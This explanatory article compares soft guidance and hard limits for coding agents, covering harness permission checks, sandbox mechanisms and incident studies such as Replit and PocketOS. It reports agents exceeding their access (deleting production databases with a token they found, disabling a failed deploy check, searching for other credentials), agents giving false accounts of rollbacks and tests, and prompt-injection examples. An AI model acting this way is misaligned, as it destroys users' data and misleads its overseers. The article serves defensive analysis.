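# Guiding or Sandboxing Coding Agents: What Soft Guidance and Hard Limits Each Protect Against

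## What is the difference between guiding a coding agent and confining it?

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It reads and edits a project's files, runs commands and tests, and continues until it finishes the task or needs an answer from the user. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. These agents often run on a developer's own machine, under the developer's account, so a wrong command from the agent does the same damage as one from the developer.

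Developers have two broad ways to keep a coding agent in bounds. Soft guidance consists of instructions or feedback that make an out-of-bounds action less likely but still possible. A hard limit is a fixed restriction enforced outside the model, so it holds whatever the model decides. In everyday talk, people call both "guardrails". *Guardrails*, a short explainer for developers, uses the term for type checkers, linters, file access restrictions and mandatory human review. But an agent can ignore a linter's warning, while a file access restriction blocks the read or write.

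### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. A second program, the harness, carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results to it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives OpenAI's account of this cycle. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, an action such as editing a file or running a command. The harness performs the requested action, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a final message, which ends the cycle.

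*Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of UT Austin course slides, divides each step an agent takes into three layers: the model chooses an action, the harness checks it against policy and routes it, and the operating system or a remote service carries it out. Nothing changes on disk until the harness runs the tool. Most of the controls developers use apply between the model's request and its execution.

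How much the harness can determine about a tool call depends on the tool. A built-in tool for reading or editing takes a file path, so the harness can identify the file involved. But through the shell, the command line a developer uses to start other programs, the agent can run any command that the user could, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. One line of text may start a program that starts several more. *Why Do Coding Agents Need a Sandbox?* gives the example of `npm install`, which fetches the packages a JavaScript project depends on. The user approves those two words, and the package manager then downloads code and runs whatever scripts the packages declare, none of which the user saw when approving.

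These programs can also use the developer's credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens), which let the agent act in the developer's name on systems beyond the machine it runs on, such as a code host, a database or a cloud account.

### One request, from prompt to command

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work in git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. Developers keep some on their own machines and some on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Something could have intervened at seven points.

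1. Before the user types anything, the harness loads standing text into the prompt. That includes the rules file, a text file in the repository, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that tells the agent how to behave. A line there about leaving shared branches alone would have been in the prompt from the start.
2. The user writes the request. "Delete my merged local branches" would have left much less to infer.
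3. The model requests a list of branches, and the harness runs the command. Claude Code runs read-only git commands without asking. This step does no harm itself, but tool output is also where prompt injection gets in: instructions planted in content the agent reads, meant to turn it from the user's task. A filter can screen the output before it reaches the model.
4. The model requests the delete, and the harness checks the request before running it. Anthropic documents the order of checks for programs built on Claude Code: hooks, deny rules, ask rules, the session's permission mode, allow rules, and finally a decision by the surrounding application. A hook is a script that the harness runs automatically before or after a tool call, and it can block the call or send the agent a message. A deny rule refuses any command that matches it. An ask rule triggers an approval prompt, a pause in which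 the user must allow or refuse the action.
5. The harness starts the command. If the shell runs in a sandbox, an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine restricts the files and network addresses a process can reach, the delete fails unless the shared server is on the list of permitted addresses.
6. The request arrives at the server with the developer's credentials, and the server can refuse it if those credentials carry no right to delete. A network rule can't do this job, because the same address serves harmless reads, ordinary uploads and deletions.
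7. The result returns to the model. A hook can comment on it and the user can read it, but by then the branches are gone from the server. Claude Code's own undo function restores edited files and doesn't reach remote systems.

Some users remove the pause at point 4 by running the agent in bypass mode, which has no approval prompts or action review. Claude Code's deny rules and blocking hooks still apply in this mode.

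A restriction can appear twice in this sequence, as text and as enforcement. Bolin explains that Codex puts a description of the sandbox into the prompt, including which folders the agent may write to and when to ask for permission. This helps the model avoid some attempts that the operating system would block anyway. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code. Text in the prompt or in CLAUDE.md shapes what the model tries to do, while the harness enforces permission rules that determine what it is allowed to do.

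### Acceptable actions and reachable actions

This section uses some notation to distinguish the effects of these controls. The notation is not standard in the field.

Let A be the acceptable solution space, which contains all the actions and results the user would accept for a task, whether or not the user spelled them out. Let R be the set of actions the agent can reach with its tools, files, network access and credentials. Actions in R but not in A are exposure, because the agent could take them even though the user wouldn't accept them. If an action is in A but not in R, the agent cannot do that work.

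The closest published parallel is *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark for agents that do more than the user asked. Under its definition, an action is overeager if the prompt neither explicitly nor implicitly authorises it and the action either changes something (a file, a running process, the git history) or reads from a listed sensitive location, such as the folder that holds a developer's login keys. Plans that the agent never carries out do not count. The definition leaves out the user's goal because the benchmark's tasks are all harmless. In general use, an overeager action serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised.

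Their leading example shows why nobody can simply write A down. A user asks an agent to tidy a folder with five files: two pieces of trash, two project files, and an old backup that holds the only copy of the production credentials. The request doesn't mention the backup, but almost any user would put deleting it outside A, and would have trouble listing in advance everything else that belongs outside A. A also covers results, so it is broader than a list of permissions. An agent that makes a test suite pass by deleting the failing test may have touched only files it was allowed to edit, but most users would reject the result.

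A hard limit shrinks R. Guidance leaves R as it was and lowers the chance that the agent picks an action outside A. The expected harm of a task is then

H = Σ p(a) · c(a), summed over every action a that is in R but not in A,

where p(a) is the probability that the agent takes the action and c(a) is what it costs when it does. A good rules file lowers p. A sandbox or a withheld credential removes whole terms from the sum. Backups lower c, and so does anything else that reduces the blast radius, which is everything that one action could damage.

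Suppose, for illustration, that one task in a thousand ends in a wrongful delete on the server, and each takes forty hours to put right. The expected harm is 2.4 minutes per task. A rules file that halves the probability reduces that to 1.2 minutes. A credential without the right to delete reduces it to zero. If one task in fifty needs such a delete, and the developer now spends three minutes doing it by hand, the credential adds an average of under four seconds of work per task. Cutting off the network altogether also reduces the harm to zero. But if half of all tasks need a download or an upload, and each of those now takes the developer ten minutes, the ban adds an average of five minutes per task, about twice the harm avoided. Both are hard limits, but the credential cuts R close to the edge of A, while the network ban also removes much of A.

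The formula simplifies by adding up the damage from each action as if the losses were independent, though the same branch can't be lost twice. It also treats p as a property of the agent and the task. That assumption fails under prompt injection, because an attacker is steering the agent towards the most damaging action available. An estimate of p from ordinary work is of little use in that case, but the attacker still can't make the agent take an action outside R.

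Shrinking R can raise p for what remains. In another case from Anthropic's log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task. The failed login was a kind of limit, and instead of asking what to do, the agent looked for a way past it by searching the machine's settings for other access tokens.

R is also harder to shrink than it looks from a settings file, because it is a set of effects and many different commands can produce the same effect. Anthropic warns that a deny rule for a shell command matches the text of the command as the model usually writes it and is not a security boundary around the program. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing* treats such patterns as protection against accidents. A deny rule therefore blocks one way of producing an effect but may leave the effect in R.

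### Who enforces, and how the decision comes about

The terms "hard" and "soft" combine two separate questions. The first is whether the agent's own model enforces the limit by complying with it, or something outside the model enforces it. The second is whether a fixed rule or a judgement settles each case. The answers for five common controls are as follows.

| | A fixed rule decides | A judgement decides |
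|---|---|---|
| **The agent's model has to comply** | Lint message | Rules file |
| **Something outside the model enforces** | Sandbox | Approval prompt, action classifier |

A rules file guides a coding agent through written instructions. The model has to interpret a sentence such as "don't touch shared branches", decide whether it covers the case at hand, and then act on it. A sandbox confines the agent through the operating system, which applies a list of paths and addresses regardless of what the command is for or whether the model would have followed the rule.

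The lint message's place in the table is less obvious. A linter checks source code against fixed rules, so its verdict is mechanical, but the message only goes back to the model as text, which the model may ignore. If a team attaches the same linter to a hook that blocks the edit, the control moves down a row even though its rules haven't changed. Hooks have no cell of their own because the script a hook runs may apply a fixed test or consult another model, and may block the action or only comment on it.

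An approval prompt is enforced from outside the agent because the harness waits for a person to judge a command before it runs. This protection depends on the person's attention. After many harmless prompts, a person may develop approval fatigue, the habit of approving prompts without reading them. The harness still waits for approval, but the person no longer evaluates the command.

An action classifier is a separate model that reads a proposed action in context and allows or blocks it. Claude Code's auto mode uses one, and according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on the company's Pro, Max and Team plans use that mode from 14 August 2026. By Anthropic's account, the classifier would block the branch deletion because the request was vague and the action was destructive and irreversible. The classifier combines features of guidance and hard limits.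 The agent's model can't override its decision, but that decision depends on an interpretation of what the user meant, which can be wrong, as it can with a rules file.

In the formula, a sandbox removes a term from the sum, while a classifier multiplies that term by its false-negative rate, the share of dangerous actions it lets through. Multiplying by this rate is accurate only if the classifier is no more likely to miss very harmful actions than less harmful ones, and if the agent doesn't keep trying variants until one passes. The classifier also blocks a share of harmless actions, called the false-positive rate, and the agent has to do that work inside A another way or not at all. The same calculation applies to an approval prompt, using the rate at which the human reviewer misses dangerous actions, and approval fatigue pushes that rate towards one.

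Other authors draw different distinctions. Böckeler (2026), in *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, separates "computational" controls, such as tests and linters, from "inferential" ones, in which a model interprets text or code. This is close to the distinction between the table's columns. She also separates guides, which steer the agent before it acts, from sensors, which give it something to correct afterwards. She is writing mainly about code quality, where late corrections are easy, but a branch deleted from a shared server is harder to correct afterwards. For any permission system, UT Austin asks what the agent can touch and when it must ask. Codex has a separate setting for each. Both settings act from outside the model, so this distinction divides only the lower row of the table and doesn't cover rules files or lint messages.

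Limits outside the model can be enforced at two levels. According to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, the harness enforces permission rules within its own process before a tool runs, while the core of the operating system enforces the sandbox on a shell command and every program it starts. The sandbox therefore still applies after a command has passed the deny rules and begun running, even if it launches an install script that nobody saw in the prompt.

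## What damage do coding agents do, and why?

Coding agents have overwritten source code, deleted home folders, leaked login keys and wiped databases holding companies' live data. Most recorded cases involve no attacker. The agent took a step its user would have refused while working on the user's task, and nothing outside the model stopped it.

### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic designed Claude Code's auto mode around four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. The company's internal incident log contains examples of two of them.

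One of the four is overeager behaviour. In one logged case, an agent ran a deploy command, which puts new code into service, and when the command failed a preliminary check, the agent ran it again with the check switched off. Another agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database.

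An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect, for instance by assuming that a shared resource is a test copy. One user in the log told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic doesn't give a cause for this case, but a wrong guess about which job the user meant fits best as an honest mistake.

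Another cause is prompt injection. Anthropic gives an illustrative example, but no logged case, in which a file tells the agent to send the project's secret settings to a web address "for validation". The remaining cause is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic evaluates every model for this before release, but wrote that it did not see it in practice.

Overeagerness and honest mistakes are hard to tell apart. Anthropic calls the branch deletion described earlier overeager, but also traces it to a misinterpreted instruction. The difference matters for guidance because a mistaken agent needs better information, such as a label that marks a server as production, while an overeager agent may have all the information and still need a rule that makes it ask first. A hard limit works the same way in both cases, since a credential without the right to delete can't be used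 to delete anything, whatever led the agent to try.

### A study of 290 public reports

While Anthropic's log comes from inside one company, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 are GitHub issues (public bug reports), 31 come from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of security flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61), Cursor (37), Gemini (32) and Copilot (28). The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

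They then sorted the 290 reports by how far the harm had gone. There were 158 incidents, in which someone confirmed actual harm, and 49 exploits, in which someone demonstrated a working attack path. The other 83 were weaknesses, or flaws with no demonstrated impact. The researchers developed the labels by hand on 100 reports, had an agent label all 290, reviewed its output and refined the definitions.

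The impact figures cover only the 207 incidents and exploits, and each percentage leaves out reports where the relevant fact is unknown. Overwriting is the most common kind of damage, at 44%. In some cases, agents replaced source files with placeholder text or real content with generated data. Deletion makes up 39% and leaked secrets 17%.

In 42% of the reports, the harm reached outside the project folder, to system files, the user's other files or stored secrets. One agent, asked to fix a missing file that a build needed, removed the whole set of build tools instead. In the other 58%, the harm stayed inside the project folder, where an agent needs write access to do its work.

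Users could not fully recover from the damage in 40% of cases with a known outcome. They lost everything affected in 23% and part of it in 17%, and the lost work was typically not yet committed to git. They recovered easily in 31% and with substantial effort in 29%.

In 68% of the cases where the bug report records how the agent reacted to the harm it caused, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In 21% it acknowledged the harm and apologised, and in the remaining 11% it made false claims, such as invented test results or recovery steps that didn't exist. Zhong and colleagues call these lies, though a false statement in a bug report can't establish that a model meant to deceive. Most users (83%) noticed the harm at once, but 10% found out later and 8% never did. These unnoticed cases come from security researchers and typically involve stolen credentials.

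### Model, harness and user

Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in all 290 reports, asking what the model, the harness and the user each contributed. One report can have several causes, so the counts overlap.

| Role | Cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Model (168 reports)** | Took an action that didn't match the user's intent | 130 |
| | Didn't follow an explicit instruction | 56 |
| | Followed an attacker's planted instructions | 21 |
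| **Harness (218 reports)** | Had a guardrail that failed | 147 |
| | Applied a fixed policy that didn't suit the task | 130 |
| **User (105 reports)** | Let actions run without approval | 80 |
| | Approved a prompt that didn't reveal the effect | 31 |

The 130 mismatched actions include 76 in which the model pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files it should have archived. In 50, it had the right goal but the wrong scope, which is close to what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but the agent deleted all the project's code. In 27, the model made a mistake in using a tool. An agent trying to remove a file named "~" deleted the user's home folder, because the shell reads "~" as the home folder.

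Prompt injection appears in 21 reports. Even if all of those were incidents, they would make up only 13% of the 158 cases of confirmed harm.

The harness has the highest count, partly because the researchers counted failures to prevent harm as causes, as well as actions that produced it. In 77 reports, a restriction on the agent's built-in file tools didn't extend to the shell, so the agent could use the shell to reach the same file. In 52, a filter checked a command's text but didn't detect its effect. In 41, a sandbox either blocked legitimate work or left valuable files within reach.

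The 83 weaknesses may also raise this number, since many reports of a flaw without any damage are likely to be about a faulty guardrail. But even if every weakness and exploit counted against the harness, they would make up only 132 of its 218 reports. The other 86 would be incidents, more than half of the 158 in total. By the researchers' labels, missing or faulty limits therefore played a part in most of the confirmed harm.

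Those labels also suit the remedy the researchers built, YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes for review. The researchers argue from the reports that control over files should move from the agent to the file system. The individual cases still support their main point that a model's error usually does damage only after a second failure. The three roles add up to 491 attributions over 290 reports, or about 1.7 per report.

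Some of the 80 reports of automatic approval involve users who had switched to bypass mode to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In the 31 cases of uninformative approval, a person looked at a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do.

### What public reports leave out

None of these figures is a rate, because people file reports when something goes wrong and nobody counted the sessions in which an agent did its job. A developer can't use them to work out how likely an agent is to delete a file, so the study gives no estimate of p in the formula for expected harm.

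The shares are also uncertain because some incidents are more likely to be reported than others. Someone who lost a year of work is more likely to write about it than someone who restored a file in ten seconds, so the 40% for unrecoverable harm is probably too high. Silent leaks bias that figure downward, because users can't report a stolen key they never notice. Companies also have reasons to keep their own accidents private.

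The number of reports per harness doesn't show which harness is safer. Claude Code has 97 reports and Copilot has 28, but the difference could reflect how many people use each one, how much freedom they give it, or how readily they report bugs on GitHub, where seven in ten of the reports come from.

The study is also limited to files on the user's machine, so it leaves out the best-documented kind of accident, in which an agent deletes a remote database.

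### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent July 2025 building an app on Replit, a platform where users describe the software they want and an agent writes and runs it. TechTarget follows the project through his posts on X. On 17 July, his eighth day, Lemkin complained that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. On 18 July, he wrote in a post reproduced by The Stack that the agent had deleted the production database.

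This happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to SaaStr, the agent's instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters, but it kept changing code. After some database queries returned no results, it ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr writes that Replit had no way to enforce one. The app also had a single database for development and live use, which the SaaStr team had not realised. The agent could therefore reach the live data from its ordinary workspace, without having to find a credential or get past a restriction.

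The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work. This was false, and Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself. Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that covers database changes, but according to SaaStr, the agent had no access to the company's internal documentation on backups. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

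When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked at the empty results. The press repeated this widely, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did. A model's account of its own past behaviour is also generated text, and this agent had just been wrong about a simple feature of the platform it ran on. The evidence for the commands, the freeze and the shared database is stronger.

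Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and within days announced changes. Replit would automatically separate development from production databases, improve its rollback system and add a planning mode in which the agent can discuss the project without changing it. SaaStr welcomed the separation, which would have kept the executive records out of the agent's reach, but doubted that a planning mode was an enforceable freeze.

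### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was the one built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials didn't match. It set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. That required an API token, a key that lets a program send commands to Railway, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task.

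Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one request to delete a volume, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. This took nine seconds. The volume held both live data and Railway's volume-level backups, and the newest other copy Crane could find was three months old.

The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

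Written rules were in force throughout. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it quoted a rule against guessing and another against destructive git commands that the user hadn't requested. Crane says the quoted rules match Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's rules. Read literally, the second rule didn't cover the deletion, which wasn't a git command, but most developers would have seen at once that it applied. The agent also wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging.

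If that is right, the case combines two of Anthropic's causes. The company gives using a token the agent happened to find as one of its examples of overeager behaviour, and mistaking a production resource for a test one as its example of an honest mistake. The agent's statement is no better evidence of motive than the one in the Replit case, but the rules the agent quoted can be checked against the files.

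Railway's post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane on the main events. The deletion request carried a valid token, and Railway's systems treated it like a request from any deployment script. The same deletion made on Railway's website would have taken effect only after 48 hours. Railway has since recovered the database, which Tom's Hardware also reports, and has extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

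The two accounts disagree about whether the token could have been narrower. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that some tokens were limited to one workspace, one project or even one environment, but concedes that the steps for creating a token made the broadest kind the easiest choice. This doesn't fully answer Crane, because apart from a login system for third-party apps, the options Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works but not what it can do there. If the domains belonged to the production service, a token for managing them would have needed access to production, which also held the volume.

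A sandbox might have helped, but neither account specifies where on the machine the token was stored. If its file was in the project folder, an agent confined to that folder could still have read it. Blocking connections to Railway would have stopped the deletion, but also any legitimate work that needed Railway.

### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

The third case is smaller, and Amazon disputes what it means. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 after engineers let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, make some changes. The newspaper's sources said the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", an account that Reuters and The Standard relayed.

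Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the event affected one service, a cloud cost-tracking tool, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It also denied the Financial Times' claim of a second outage. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, The Decoder reports. The newspaper's sources said that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers hadn't needed the usual approval from a colleague.

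The two explanations are compatible. Amazon describes R, the set of actions the agent could reach, and the Financial Times describes which of those actions the agent took. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have caused the same outage. But Amazon didn't say in its published reply whether Kiro chose to delete the environment, so it's unclear whether a person would have done the same.

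Attribution came up again in March, when Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference to AI had disappeared before the meeting where staff were to discuss the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. Counts of "AI incidents" depend partly on who classifies them, because a company can describe the same event as an AI failure or an access failure.

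### Which control would have stopped each one

| | Replit | PocketOS | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Instruction in force** | A code freeze, with eleven warnings in capitals | Rules against guessing and against unrequested destructive git commands | None reported |
| **Access the agent held** | The app's only database, live data included | A token with full rights over the Railway account | The engineer's permissions, which were broader than expected |
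| **What was lost** | About 2,400 records, later recovered | The production database, later recovered, and over a day of normal business | One cost-tracking service in one region, for 13 hours according to the Financial Times |
| **Control that would have stopped it** | A separate production database, out of the agent's reach | A token without the right to delete volumes | A narrower role, or a second person who refused the change |

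The last row is a judgement made in hindsight, but it is close to what the companies did next. Replit separated the databases, and Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production. Unlike Replit's measure, Amazon's depends on the reviewer's attention, because a reviewer can still approve a bad change. Railway's 48-hour delay doesn't limit what an agent can do. An agent with a token like the one in the PocketOS case can still request the deletion of a volume, but the owner now has two days to reverse it.

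## What does a sandbox protect, and what does it leave exposed?

A sandbox protects whatever is outside the folders and network addresses that it lets a process use. Inside those bounds, the agent can still do anything the developer could. The sandbox also works only on the machine where the command runs, so it can't stop a remote service from carrying out a request that has a valid token, as happened to PocketOS.

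### One sandboxed command

Suppose a developer has turned on Claude Code's sandbox, and the agent runs `npm install` to fetch a JavaScript project's packages. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* (as of June 2026) describes the rules that apply.

The harness applies its deny rules and then starts the command inside the sandbox. In auto-allow mode, the sandbox boundary replaces the approval prompt, though a command to delete the home folder or another critical system path still triggers a prompt. Users who want more control can keep all the ordinary prompts as well as the sandbox.

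Inside the sandbox, the package manager can write only to the project folder and its subfolders, so it can't change the shell's startup files or the system's own programs. Some tools need to write elsewhere, and Anthropic says npm may be one of them. In that case, Anthropic recommends giving the tool write access to the extra folder rather than exempting it from the sandbox entirely.

The limits on reading are much looser. By default, the command can read the whole computer, including the files where developers keep cloud credentials and login keys, unless the user blocks those files. It also inherits the harness's environment variables, which are settings passed from one program to another and often include access tokens. An optional setting removes Anthropic's and the cloud providers' credentials from these variables.

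The command has no direct connection to the internet. Its traffic goes through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, which checks the name of each requested host against a list of permitted domains. The list starts empty, and the first request to a new domain prompts the user for permission. If the user allows the site that hosts the packages, the download goes ahead. But the proxy doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't inspect what a program sends to a permitted host. Anthropic also warns that a program can sometimes disguise which host it is contacting.

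Install scripts and any other programs that the command starts inherit the same limits. The same is true in Codex, where the sandbox covers git, package managers and test runners as well as the agent's own file operations, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Claude Code sandboxes only shell commands and the programs they start, and controls its built-in file tools with permission rules. It merges the paths from those rules into the sandbox's settings, so a rule against reading a file also applies to shell commands.

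If an install script tries to write to the home folder, the operating system blocks the write and the command fails. The model has to infer the cause from the command's output. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reports that agents at Cursor kept retrying the same command without requesting wider access. Cursor's engineers changed the output to show which restriction caused the failure and, in some cases, to recommend requesting more permissions. After this change, scores on the company's internal benchmark improved significantly, though Haugland gives no figure.

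After a command fails in the sandbox, the agent may ask to rerun it with fewer restrictions. In Claude Code, the model can ask to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and the user has to approve. Gemini CLI shows the user which extra permissions the command needs and grants them for that run only, according to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*. In Cursor's Auto-review mode, a classifier reviews the rerun, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*.

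At this point judgement replaces the hard limit, and a tired user or a mistaken classifier can let the command run outside the sandbox. Claude Code has a strict setting that removes this option. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, keeps one limit fixed. Its agent can't even request write access to git's internal folder, because scripts stored there can run later, outside the sandbox.

### The mechanisms underneath

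These products rely on operating system features, most of which predate coding agents. Several of these features restrict what a program can perform through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory and network connections.

| Mechanism | What it does |
|---|---|
| **Seatbelt** | Part of macOS. Applies a written profile of permitted operations to a command and every program it starts. |
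| **bubblewrap** | A Linux program. Starts a command in a namespace, a separate view of the system that contains only the folders placed in it. |
| **Landlock** | Part of the Linux kernel. Restricts which files and folders a process can use. |
| **seccomp** | Part of the Linux kernel. Blocks chosen system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. |
| **Container** | Gives programs their own file system but shares the host's kernel. |
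| **gVisor** | Puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between a container and the host's kernel. |
| **Virtual machine** | Runs a complete system with its own kernel. |

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all use Seatbelt on a Mac. On Linux, Claude Code and Codex use bubblewrap with seccomp added, while Cursor uses Landlock and seccomp directly. On Windows, Claude Code and Cursor need WSL2, a Linux environment inside Windows, but Codex also has a native Windows sandbox.

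Haugland explains why Cursor chose Seatbelt, which Apple introduced in 2007 and deprecated in 2016. Containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. Apple's newer App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run, and programs the agent had written or altered could then have inherited Cursor's trusted status.

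A virtual machine gives stronger separation than a container. Docker, whose own sandboxes are small virtual machines, notes that containers share the host's kernel. A flaw in that kernel could therefore let a program in a container reach the host. Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work, because most Cowork users can't judge a shell command. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, only the folder the user selects and a Claude settings folder are visible inside the virtual machine.

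The virtual machine caused two problems. At first the whole agent ran inside it, so any failure at startup made Cowork unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent loop outside and left only code execution inside. The virtual machine also prevents a company's security software on the host from monitoring what happens inside, so administrators have to retrieve event logs afterwards.

### What the products do by default

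The table shows the companies' documented settings for local use. Where the sandbox is off by default, the last three columns show its settings once a user turns it on.

| | Sandbox on by default? | Commands can write to | Commands can read | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Code** (June 2026) | No | The project folder | The whole computer | No domains until the user allows them |
| **Codex** (June 2026) | Yes | The workspace and temporary folders | Files on the computer | Off |
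| **Cursor** (October 2026) | Yes, for commands that work within its limits | The workspace and temporary folders | The whole computer | A built-in list of common development sites |
| **Gemini CLI on a Mac** (August 2026) | No | The project folder | Most files | Open |

Codex has the strictest network setting of the four. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a command that needs the network requires approval unless the user has enabled access. Codex also makes git's folder and its own settings folder read-only, although both are in the workspace. For a folder without version control, it recommends starting in a mode that allows no edits. Quantum Zeitgeist's *How OpenAI Limits Codex to Workspace Files, No Internet Access*, which draws on an OpenAI engineer's account, reports that Codex can read files on the user's computer but write only in the workspace.

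Cursor has recommended Auto-review as its default since 29 May 2026. On 1 October it added an option that makes the agent ask before reading outside the workspace, but the default still lets the agent read everything. Even with that option on, the agent can read system libraries, programming tools and certificates, because ordinary commands need them to run.

Cursor's list of permitted sites saves the user many prompts, since it covers the main sources of packages. It also includes GitHub, GitLab and Google's cloud interfaces, where anyone with an account can store data. Anthropic warns that allowing a site as broad as GitHub can let data leak.

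Gemini CLI's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. On a Mac, its default profile restricts file writes but leaves the network open. Users can choose a stricter profile, a container or gVisor. Google is replacing Gemini CLI for many users, as it announced in *An important update*. It stopped serving the tool to free individual accounts and to Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers on 18 June 2026, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. Standard and Enterprise customers keep access.

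The successor, Antigravity CLI, also starts with its sandbox off. By default, it asks before any command or file change that the user has not already approved, according to Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI*, which covers version 1.1.27, from September 2026. Access outside the workspace is also off by default. A user can choose to let commands run without prompts, either inside an isolated container or directly on the machine.

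An open network matters most when the agent can also read secrets. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits, because an agent with network access can send out any credential it can read, and an agent that can change system files can give itself network access. A leak is possible if a command can read even one credential and reach even one site where an outsider could collect it, so preventing leaks requires blocking either every credential or every such site. By this reasoning, Gemini CLI's default profile on a Mac prevents commands from overwriting files outside the project but does little to prevent leaks.

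OpenAI takes a middle course with its own staff. It requires Codex to run inside the sandbox, where it allows the network destinations it expects the agent to need, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### How many interruptions a sandbox saves

Vendors promote sandboxes partly as a way to interrupt developers less. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Haugland reported in February 2026 that sandboxed agents in Cursor stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

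A developer who would otherwise face 50 interruptions a day would face 8 under the first figure and 30 under the second. The two percentages come from different products, and one counts permission prompts while the other counts stops, so they don't show that Anthropic's sandbox works better. Claude Code also had many prompts to remove, because at the time it asked before most edits and commands.

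Neither company gives the number of sessions or the kinds of task behind its figure. Cursor compared sandboxed agents with unsandboxed ones, and if the sandboxed agents had simpler tasks, that would explain part of the difference. Only a third of requests on supported platforms ran in Cursor's sandbox at the time. If those requests were otherwise typical, the saving across all requests was about 13%.

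Both figures measure convenience, although Anthropic describes the reduction as safe. The safety argument is that developers who see fewer prompts will read each one more carefully, and that the remaining prompts concern actions that cross the sandbox's boundary. This is plausible, but neither company reports how often developers caught dangerous actions with and without the sandbox.

### Credentials as a limit of their own

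A remote service will normally do whatever a credential permits, so the rights attached to the credential are a hard limit in themselves.

The simplest limit is to withhold credentials from the agent. When Codex runs in OpenAI's cloud, OpenAI makes secrets available during setup, when the environment installs what the project needs, and removes them before the agent starts. The agent then can't use or leak them, whatever it tries. It also can't do work that requires them, such as running a test against a live service.

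Another approach lets the agent use a credential without holding it. On Cloudflare's platform, a proxy outside the sandbox can add the credential to outgoing requests. This prevents theft because the credential is never inside the sandbox, but it doesn't by itself prevent misuse. If the proxy adds a token to every request to a given host, it adds the token to requests to delete a database as well as requests to read one.

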